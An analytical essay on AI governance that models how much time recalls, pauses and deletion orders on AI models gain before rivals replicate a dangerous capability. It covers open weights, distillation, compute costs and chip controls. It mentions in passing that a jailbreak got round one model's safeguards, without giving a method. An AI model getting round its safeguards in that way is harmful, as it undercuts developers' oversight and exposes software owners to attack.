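# Replication lag and the value of AI model recalls, pauses and deletion orders

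## Recalls, pauses, deletion orders and replication lag

Governments and AI developers can recall a model that people already use, pause the training or release of stronger ones, or delete a model. If the concern is a dangerous capability, any of these steps helps only until someone else has a model with the same capability. The time between the first developer reaching that capability and the next is the replication lag, and it limits what these steps can achieve.

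On June 12, 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the ability apparently at issue, finding flaws in software, was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. But two weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI was limiting the release of a new model of its own at the government's request, which suggests that at least one rival was not far behind. It is therefore unclear how much time the order gained and whether that time was useful.

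### Weights and who holds them

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers learned during training. A program feeds examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialized chips. After training, the weights stay fixed and can be stored in a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Producing the files for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

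A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and other people use the model through a hosted service. They send text to servers the developer controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can log it, refuse it, ban the account that sent it or tighten the safeguards overnight. The developer can also stop serving the model altogether, which is how Anthropic complied with the June order within hours.

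An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", although most developers don't release the training data or training code. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a developer who publishes weights can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, or withdraw the model. The loss is permanent. A site that hosts the files can take them down, which will stop many casual users but won't affect copies on private machines.

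*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The point carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. The framework also lists benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny and defenders' ability to run a model on their own premises. A government that orders the withdrawal of a closed model can reverse the order a month later, but a developer's decision to publish weights binds everyone, including later governments.

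### What each order stops

A recall takes a model already in use out of service, either by its developer's choice or by order. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure that aims at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of an AI system already supplied to customers, or at its return to the provider. Withdrawal, a separate term in the Act, means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The idea of a return comes from the law on physical products and fits them better than files, since sending back one copy of a file leaves all the others in place. The Act uses the same terms for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The measures on the European Commission's *Article 93* page include a request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

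A recall stops use of a model but leaves the weights on the developer's disks, so it is easy to undo. Anthropic had Fable 5 back in service around the world by July 1, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Because a recall turns off only the developer's own service, it works on closed models but largely fails on open ones, which others can keep running.

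A pause halts the training or release of stronger models, for a fixed or open period, while existing models keep running. If the pause begins before training, a rival has no weights to steal and no outputs to learn from, so it has to develop the new ability itself. If the pause covers only release, the finished model is on a server and could still be stolen.

A deletion order requires a developer to destroy a model's weights, and sometimes the data used to train them. If the model is closed and never leaked, the order can eliminate every copy, and the developer would have to train the model again to get it back. That should be easier than the first time, because the engineers keep their code, what they learned and, unless the order covers it, the data. If the weights are already public, deletion removes the developer's copy but not the copies other people have downloaded.

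### What counts as replication

Replication lag is the time from when one developer first has a capability until a given other actor can use an adequate substitute for it. An adequate substitute is a model good enough for the task that makes the original dangerous, even if it is weaker overall. The term comes from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents an economic model of when to release AI models openly. Commey defines adequacy for a stated capability and the period over which a decision-maker cares about it. For example, a model might replace the original for finding software vulnerabilities but be of little use for carrying out an intrusion without human help. A withdrawn model can therefore have a shorter lag for one danger than for another.

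This makes it harder than it looks to tell whether a rival has caught up. On April 30, 2026, AISI published an evaluation comparing an earlier Mythos model with one from a second developer. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the second model scored 71.4% on expert-level cybersecurity tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed a simulated 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. The two models were interchangeable on those tests. But AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and an intruder would face both in a well-defended company. The result is therefore good evidence that the second model can substitute for Mythos on the skills tested, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a real attack.

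A substitute need not be a single model, either. Much of what an AI system can do depends on the software around the model, which splits up the work, runs tools and checks results. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports experiments, run without a frontier model, that succeeded on all nine flaws when specialists had spent months building such software and on none when the model worked alone. In this case, whether an adequate substitute existed depended on who was using the model.

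An actor's replication lag lasts until it can use a substitute model, so having the files is not enough. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips, linked together, to run Kimi K3. A national laboratory can arrange that, but a small hospital that downloads the files on the same day cannot run the model, and its lag continues. For this reason, Commey warns against treating the gap between two release dates as the time an actor needs to obtain a working substitute, or as the time until an attack. Researchers usually measure release dates because they are public, while the other two quantities mostly are not.

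There are two kinds of replication lag. The closed-rival lag is the time until another developer offers a comparable closed model with its own safeguards. The open-weight lag is the time until a comparable model can be downloaded, after which no provider can withdraw it. When the closed-rival lag ends, customers of the recalled model can switch to the rival, and the order loses much of its commercial point. The danger also returns, but in a more limited form, because the rival still sees the requests, can ban abusers and may itself receive an order. But if the rival's safeguards are weaker than those of the recalled model, the recall has moved users to a less safe model.

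The end of the open-weight lag is more serious than the end of the lag before a competitor sells an equivalent model, because anyone with the hardware can then strip the safeguards and pass on the altered copy with nobody watching. AISI therefore treats the time before that point as time for the people who defend computer systems to prepare. The most capable models in its tests have always been closed, so on that record the open-weight lag is the longer of the two. The argument that a recall is pointless because a competitor sells the same thing doesn't address the open-weight lag.

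### Dangers that return and faults that do not

All of this applies to capability hazards, which are dangers that come from what a model can do and so return with any comparable model. Skill at finding exploitable flaws in software is an example. It applies much less to a model-specific defect, a fault that a rival's model need not share. If a chatbot has acquired a tendency to encourage users in dangerous plans, taking it offline protects those users even when five equally able chatbots without that tendency are on sale. The developer can keep the model offline until it has fixed the fault, and the replication lag hardly affects the value of doing so. The lag also hardly affects the value of an order that punishes a developer for training on data it had no right to use.

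A real case can involve both a model-specific defect and a capability hazard. Anthropic understood the June order to concern a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. A weakness in one product's safeguards looks like a model-specific defect, and on that view it would make sense to recall the model until the company fixed it. But the weakness was worrying because of the ability behind those safeguards, which is a capability hazard. Anthropic argued that other models would find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that was right, repairing Fable 5 would have done little to reduce the overall danger.

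Defects are also more widely shared than the definition suggests. According to Anthropic's statement, every safeguard now used in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, which would make that weakness common to all developers. Open weights spread defects more directly. Tse and colleagues describe how a few open models come to underlie a large share of other firms' products, so that a bias or security weakness in the original reappears in all of them. The developer of a closed service can correct the fault for every user at once, but a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

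### Whether an order can be worth more than the lag

The skeptical position on capability hazards is that an order is worth at most the lag that remains when it takes effect. An order removes one source of the capability, so the danger returns when a second source appears, even if the first model is gone. Time that officials spend gathering evidence or lawyers spend drafting the order reduces the lag that remains.

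Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives the main reason to expect a second source in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so a government can hope to keep track of the few who reach it. A fixed level, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year after someone first attains it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anybody with a large plot of land. Orders against dangerous capabilities nearly always target a fixed level. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related point that controlling which systems exist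 and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that if restriction can gain only a short time, the urgent task is resilience, through better patching, security help for schools and hospitals, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A government that tries to maintain restrictions for longer, they say, will have to license releases and restrict open weights, and each step will be more intrusive and achieve less. They accept, however, that a short restriction can help defenders prepare.

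The opposite view starts from that concession. It holds that an order can be valuable even if replication is certain, depending on what people do with the delay. Toner expects dangerous abilities to spread but still wants to delay this, and calls the period before they do an "adaptation buffer". There is some evidence that defenders can use such a buffer. Under Project Glasswing, a group of large US firms had early access to a frontier model while the provider's terms shut out Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that the firms with access removed hidden flaws from their software before attackers used them. This supports restricting access with an exception for defenders more than it supports a recall like the one in June, which took the models away from defenders too.

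A second argument on this side is that a model can be replicated by someone and still be hard for most people to get. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for banning even published weights that fail a safety assessment. Most users get such models from a large hosting site or rent servers from a big cloud company, and a US ban can apply to both. The files would survive underground, but ordinary firms and customers would have little wish to get them there. The ban would not stop a determined attacker or one abroad, and the article concedes this limit for places outside US jurisdiction.

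The skeptical position also depends on the order not changing the lag. That is doubtful when the same government can pressure the nearest rivals, as it did with its request to OpenAI two weeks after the June order. Such pressure can lengthen the closed-rival lag at home, but it has much less effect on a foreign laboratory that is about to publish its weights.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. Commey lists what a state agency or a well-funded criminal group can do when a model is out of reach: steal the weights, train its own model on the answers of a hosted one, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable foreign release. A hospital's security staff or an amateur attacker can often do none of these, so an order may delay the hospital longer than the agency it was meant to stop. An order's value is limited by how long those who would do harm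 need to obtain the model or a comparable one, which may be far shorter or far longer than the time until the next company announces a comparable model.

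## How much time an order can buy

The delay an order produces depends on four quantities: the replication lag (L), the model's age when officials take up the case (a), the time they need to decide on the order and enforce it (d), and how long the order lasts (D). The calculations below assume that the order removes the only source of the capability, so nobody has it until a rival produces an adequate substitute or the order ends. Numbers without a cited source are illustrations, not estimates.

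### When the lag is known

Suppose that everyone knows how long the lag is. The model's age is a + d when the order takes effect, so L − a − d of the lag remains. The order cannot win more than that, because the rival's model then appears. Nor can it win more than its own duration, because the original model then comes back. The delay won is the smaller of the two, or zero if the lag has already run out:

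delay won = max(0, min(D, L − a − d))

If the replication lag is six months, a one-year order that takes effect immediately gains 5.9 months when the model is three days old, three months when it is three months old, and nothing when it is six months old. An 18-day order, as long as the US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gains the full 18 days in the first two cases and nothing in the third.

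A slow decision shortens an order's effect as much as a late start does. If officials need a month to act against the three-day-old model, the one-year order keeps the capability away for 4.9 months instead of 5.9, and if they need three months, for 2.9. If the model is already three months old, a three-month procedure uses up all the remaining time. Timing matters less for the 18-day order, which could begin more than five months after launch and still keep the capability away for 18 days. But people could use the model throughout those five months, and the formula doesn't count harm done before the order.

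The June order came only three days after the two models' release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Such a process takes time, and if the model is already on sale, each week spent on it can shorten the delay an order achieves by a week. Reviewing models before release avoids most of this loss, because the public doesn't have the model while officials deliberate.

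In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) makes a similar subtraction for a pause agreed between two rival powers. The time a country has to answer a secret advance is the rival's catch-up time minus the time needed to respond. Catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both sides' computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year. An inspection system that needs ten months to detect cheating is therefore fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

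The lag runs from the day the developer first has the capability, which may be well before release. If the lag is six months and the developer tests the model internally for two months before launch, an order three days after launch gains 3.9 months. If an earlier model from the same developer had the dangerous ability, the lag starts with that model. Outsiders often don't know these dates, so they will tend to overestimate the lag that remains.

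### When nobody knows the date

In practice officials can't know when a substitute will arrive. The simplest assumption, which Commey also uses, is that it arrives at a constant rate λ, meaning that its chance of appearing is the same each day until it does. The average wait is then 1/λ, so a rate of two a year means an average lag of six months. The chance that no substitute has appeared after time t is e^(−λt).

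A day of the order adds a day of delay only if no substitute has appeared by then. Adding up those chances over the whole order gives:

expected delay = (1 − e^(−λD)) / λ

With an average lag of six months, an 18-day order gains about 17 days on average, because there is only a 9% chance that a substitute appears while it is in force. A one-year order gains about 5.2 months on average. This is less than the average lag because the delay ends when a substitute appears or the order expires, whichever comes first, so even a two-year lag counts for only twelve months. The gain from a one-year order varies widely, with a 39% chance that it is less than three months and a 14% chance that it is the whole year.

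| Length of the order | Expected delay, one rival | Expected delay, three independent rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 17 days | 16 days |
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 1 year | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 2 years | 5.9 months | 2.0 months |

*Each rival has an average lag of six months.*

Six months is a plausible gap before a comparable open-weight model appears. In 2026 Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months, while *How far behind are open models*, a comparison based on 17 sets of tests, found eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A one-year order gains 3.8 months if the average gap is four months, and 6.6 months if it is nine.

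### Why the fastest rival sets the result

An order withholds a capability only until the first substitute arrives. Suppose three rivals will need exactly four, nine and fourteen months to produce one. An order issued on the first day delays the capability's return by at most four months, even though the rivals' average is nine. Persuading only the four-month rival to hold back would add up to five months, until the nine-month rival finished its substitute, while persuading only the nine-month rival would add no time.

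Economists have studied the same structure in patent races, where the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), the firm values winning the patent, but society gains only from getting the invention sooner than a rival would have delivered it. The harm a developer does by being first with a dangerous capability is limited in the same way, as is the benefit of withdrawing it.

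If rivals arrive at random and independently of each other, their arrival rates add. Three rivals with a rate of two a year each have a combined rate of six a year, so the average wait for the first is two months. A one-year order gains about the same amount of time. Rates also add across routes, and Commey uses this to combine an actor's chances of building, stealing or buying a substitute. The same calculation quantifies the warning from Bernardi and colleagues that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

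Slow decisions also remove a larger share of an order's expected delay when there are more rivals. Suppose no substitute exists when officials open a case, and they take three months to issue a one-year order. With one rival, there is a 61% chance that the order arrives in time to have any effect, and the expected delay falls from 5.2 months to 3.1. With three rivals, the chance is 22%, and the expected delay falls from two months to about two weeks.

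A government can recover some of this by restricting the rivals as well. A one-year order gains 2.9 months if it also binds one of the three rivals, and 5.2 months if it binds two. It gains the full year only if it binds all three, so a lot depends on whether it reaches the last one.

### Rivals that depend on each other

Adding the rates assumes that the rivals succeed or fail independently, which Commey lists among the limits of the calculation. But AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool and buy the same chips. Suppose each of three rivals still needs six months on average, but half of its rate comes from an event that would give all three the capability at once, such as the publication of a key technique. The combined rate is then four a year instead of six, and a one-year order gains 2.9 months instead of two. If the rivals depended entirely on the shared event, they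 would count as one rival, and the order would gain 5.2 months.

Several substitutes can arrive together if they share a cause, which is a problem for a government trying to hold rivals back one at a time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper.

The withdrawn model can be one of the shared causes. *How to think about slowing AI* notes that one laboratory's progress tends to help the others, partly through published research and partly because they can study the models it deploys. Lawfare gives the example of Google, which published the design behind today's language models in 2017, after which OpenAI used it to take the lead. If rivals learn from the leader, stopping the leader slows them down, so the lag is longer after an order than before it.

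This effect could be large. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader who halts, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But Gan takes both figures from a published scenario and uses them to estimate how much the follower relies on the leader, so they don't show that real followers slow down this much. The effect should be weaker for a recall than for a halt in research, because published papers stay available and the developer's staff keep working. A recall in the first week still limits what rivals can learn from the model's answers.

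### Why age matters after all

The constant-rate formula assumes that a substitute has the same chance of appearing every day. Under that assumption, if no substitute has appeared, an order against a two-year-old model gains exactly as much time as one issued on launch day. This is wrong for most AI capabilities because rivals make progress over time. A laboratory that has spent five months training a comparable model is closer to finishing than one that started yesterday.

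The number of possible rivals also grows. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The largest investor reaches that level first, and developers with moderate budgets can reach it later. Both processes make the arrival rate rise with age.

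Commey suggests a Weibull distribution, which lets the rate change over time, as one possible improvement. The table below compares the two simpler assumptions with a Weibull version in which the rate rises in proportion to the model's age. In each case the average lag is six months and the order lasts a year. In the two random cases, no substitute has appeared by the time the order takes effect.

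| Age of the model | Fixed lag | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.9 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 5.2 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 5.2 months | 2.8 months |

The three assumptions give similar results for a new model but very different results for an old one. For an order issued within days of launch, the choice of assumption matters far less than uncertainty about the number of rivals.

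Long tails have the opposite effect. Some capabilities may be much harder to copy than others, and officials may not know which ones. Suppose that four in five take a rival three months on average and one in five takes 18 months. The overall average is still six months, but a one-year order on launch day now wins only 4.1 months, because much of that average comes from a few very long waits that outlast the order. If six months pass with no substitute, the capability is more likely than not one of the hard ones, and a one-year order issued then would win 6.3 months. Only a quarter of capabilities would get that far without a substitute, so this is no reason to delay an order, but it does mean that an order against an older model can still be worthwhile.

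Published averages can miss these long waits. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first passing a score and an open-weight model doing the same. Scores that no open-weight model has yet matched are left out of the average because their waits haven't ended. The method fairly measures the age of the gaps that open-weight models are now closing. An official considering an order needs to know how long the newest gap will last. The paper acknowledges that this is a different question, which nobody can yet answer.

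### Partial substitutes

These formulas all treat a substitute as either present or absent, but often a weaker model arrives first and can do part of the dangerous work. Suppose a rival's model provides 60% of the capability after two months and another provides the rest after six. A one-year order issued on launch day withholds all of the capability for two months and the remaining 40% for another four. Weighting each period by the share withheld gives the equivalent of 3.6 months of full delay, not six. This weighting is hard to justify in practice, because a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them may be nearly useless to an amateur and sufficient for an expert.

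Test scores can make a partial substitute look like a full one. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public, about half its figure for tests whose questions are private. The paper suggests that some developers may train on the public questions or tune their models to them, and that the gap on real work may be even larger. If so, an official who relied on public tests would conclude too early that the order had stopped working.

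An attacker can take the fastest route to a substitute, but each route may have several requirements, and it takes as long as the slowest of them. If the weights are available after four months and the chips to run them after seven, that route takes seven months.

### Short orders, long orders and safety time

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the gap between the best models and those anyone can get is "at most a few months, not years". Short orders can still be useful with a gap of that size. Against a single rival with an average lag of six months, the capability is unavailable for about 95% of an 18-day order. For a one-year order, the share is 43% with one rival and 17% with three. Fast replication mainly undermines the later part of long orders, when the order still burdens the developer and its customers but the dangerous capability is available again. Against one rival, an order that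 ended as soon as an adequate substitute appeared, with a limit of one year, would provide the same delay as a fixed one-year order and last 5.2 months on average.

The objection holds fully when a substitute already exists. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* that its tests confirmed its earlier claim that less capable models could also find the software flaws. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the lag for those tasks had ended before Fable 5 launched, and no order could have caused any delay on them. But Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. There was still a lag for that wider ability, and an 18-day order could cause up to 18 days of delay.

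An order's length can overstate how long it lowers the danger. A one-year order that causes 5.2 months of delay lowers the danger for at most 5.2 months, and for less if people do nothing useful in that time. In Commey's example, selected defenders receive a model a year before everyone else. They need two years on average to put protections in place, while an attacker needs three months on average to find a substitute. The defenders have an 11% chance of finishing first, and an endless head start would barely change that.

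Some of the delay may not last. *How to think about slowing AI* warns that progress may partly catch up with its earlier trend after a temporary slowdown, leaving less time between later advances. The value of the delay also depends on when it comes. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the case for holding a six-month pause just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study.

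Defenders can also gain time before any order exists. Toner counts the adaptation buffer from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, and so also wants better forecasting. With three independent rivals, extending an order from one year to two gives defenders less than four more hours to prepare, while a warning that comes two months earlier gives them two more months, however many rivals there are.

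## How other actors reach the same capability

A rival can build a comparable model with its own researchers, train one on the outputs of the leader's model, or obtain the leader's weights. Most rivals combine these routes. An order against a model cuts off only some of them, so the remaining lag depends partly on which ones the nearest rivals rely on.

### Independent development

Computing power was the biggest obstacle for developers who tried to train their own copy of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. The next was finding engineers who could train a model of that size. Some developers found sponsors for the computing. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, lent chips free of charge to EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. French research agencies gave €3 million to BigScience, an international project, to train its open model BLOOM.

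OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings but kept the code and the weights. EleutherAI copied the settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own, which probably saved it about two weeks. Having the code would have saved it more time, perhaps two months, but would have saved Meta's more experienced engineers only about two weeks. Secrecy about methods therefore delays weaker actors most, and the delay shrinks as others publish substitutes. Megatron-LM, free code from the chip company Nvidia for training large models, replaced much of what OpenAI had withheld, and Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it.

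An actor with chips, staff and a published recipe can replicate a model quickly. Meta produced OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, in 78 days, including 33 days of training. It released the model two years after GPT-3's announcement, but most of that time passed before the project began.

Rivals also gain from knowing that something works. GPT-3 came perhaps 11 months earlier than the trend in training runs implied, and it showed that a much larger model could do things smaller ones couldn't. Seeing this probably brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by around six months, though anything from one to 18 months is plausible. Interest rose most sharply when users began posting what they had got the hosted model to do. A recall can't undo that knowledge and may even spread it, since a government that withdraws a model over a particular ability confirms to other developers that the ability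 is real.

Leading developers now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who change companies. This movement doesn't clearly favor the followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers move in both directions and that junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

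Secrecy has not prevented replication. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less computing power. A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. Most rivals also have to find out for themselves what works. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI, for example, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the leader.

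SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. If that is right, an order is most valuable soon after a real advance in method, while rivals are still working out what the leader did.

### Falling costs

A rival that can't afford a capability today may be able to afford it later, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. In the example Pilz and colleagues give, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Suppose a capability costs C, a rival can spend B, and the cost falls g-fold each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. The rival can pay once this has fallen to B, which gives:

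wait = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

An actor with one thirtieth of the money waits 3.1 years to reach the same capability if the cost falls threefold a year, 1.5 years if it falls tenfold, and 0.8 years if it falls 60-fold.

| Cost divided by budget | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year | 60-fold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
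| 30 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

*Waits until the capability becomes affordable, for a rival whose budget stays the same. Training time comes on top.*

An actor with a hundredth of the money needed waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. The rate at which the cost falls matters more than the actor's budget, and nobody knows that rate well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods and training data, cuts the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Cheaper chips lower the cost further. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years, which would shorten the 3.1-year wait to 2.4 years but take only about three weeks off the shortest wait.

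*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates near the low end, between about threefold and fourfold. They don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the price of running models, not training them. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold to better algorithms. Running costs matter to an actor that has the weights but can't afford the hardware. They are of little use for estimating how soon that actor could train a model itself.

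The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the analysis identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to the decline. A weighted average of those lines implies that the required compute halves every two months. This estimate is closer to what a follower experiences because it counts gains from distillation and from training after the initial phase. But each line is fitted to only a few models. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60 was too high and three too low, and considered the 16- to 26-fold declines at several middle levels of capability more reasonable.

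Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from February 2026, falls between the two. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Across that range, an actor with a thirtyfold shortfall would wait between ten months and almost five years, which is too uncertain for an official to plan an order around.

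Ho also points out that some improvements save more computing on larger models, so small actors may benefit less than the average suggests. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design to the transformer, the basis of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and 26 in runs 30 times larger. A rival with a small budget may therefore see its costs fall more slowly than the leader's. The experiments covered only models that are small by current standards, so it is uncertain how far this holds at the frontier.

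Followers have nonetheless caught up faster than the formula suggests. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. With a tenfold shortfall, the formula gives a wait of 25 months if the cost of matching a capability falls threefold a year, 12 months if it falls tenfold and seven if it falls 60-fold. Yet in 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them from companies like these, trailed the closed ones by about four months in general and six to seven in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. One reason is that the shortfall for a single training run is smaller than the shortfall in company spending. Followers also increase their budgets, copy methods and train on the answers of the leader's models.

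If the rival's budget grows by a factor of b each year, the wait becomes ln(C/B)/ln(gb). For a rival with a thirtyfold shortfall, doubling the budget every year cuts the wait from 3.1 years to 1.9.

### Why the leader can stay ahead

Falling costs help the leader as well. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguished two effects of methods that need less data, and Pilz and colleagues applied the distinction to computing. The access effect makes a given level of performance affordable to more actors, and the performance effect means that a given budget buys a better model.

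Pilz and colleagues point out that by the time smaller actors can afford a dangerous capability, the large investor that reached it first has developed something better. Capabilities can therefore spread while the leader stays ahead, especially if it also spends more. For example, training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

A stable lead can mislead officials into thinking a capability is under control. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of skill can use a trailing model once it reaches that level, even if the leader has since gone further. The lead also matters less when extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing and latecomers catch up.

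Defenders can still use the lead to fix software flaws first, as the firms in Project Glasswing did. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, because designing a toxic agent could take a less capable model than finding a cure.

### Export controls on chips

Governments can also increase the shortfall. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and announced further restrictions in November 2026. Such controls reduce B in the formula, and they add less delay when methods improve faster. Halving the computing power a rival could use would lengthen its wait by 7.6 months if training costs fell threefold a year, 3.6 months if they fell tenfold, and two months if they fell 60-fold.

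Controls can do more than this by slowing the growth of a rival's computing power year after year. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, as suggesting that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because US companies are building data centers on an enormous scale while China lags in making its own chips. Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. Over the longer term, the gap depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers improve.

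Chip controls constrain a rival much less once it has the weights. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. A country with too few chips to train a frontier model could still run one that someone else had published.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower avoid repeating some of the computing the leader has already done. The follower sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. In the original 2015 sense of the term, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible output. Companies that distill a rival's hosted model usually have only its text to work with. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore calls today's practice a use of synthetic data, meaning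 training text written by a model.

Training a model on another model's answers can take little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that the practice has since moved from universities into industry. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

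A model can learn far more from another model's worked solutions than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on grade-school math problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On harder competition problems, the worked solutions helped much less, raising the score to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% from final answers alone.

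This gives providers a reason to show only a summary of a model's reasoning. In the same experiments, the student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but it still learned something. Providers can make distillation less effective, but rivals can still benefit from training on any answers that are useful to customers.

Student models also lose more on broad knowledge than on narrow skills. Epoch AI gives figures for smaller models that learned from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. The largest student scored 94% on competition math, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest scored 84% on the math and 34% on the science.

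The ability to complete long tasks is even harder to copy. A student model that learns from successful examples rarely sees how to recover from a mistake. When it makes one, it faces a situation its training didn't cover and is likely to make another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a distilled model can therefore come close to its teacher's benchmark scores without matching its ability to recover. Such a model might find software flaws almost as well as the original but fail at an intrusion that takes dozens of steps. To teach a model to recover, developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. This requires their own computing power and practice environments.

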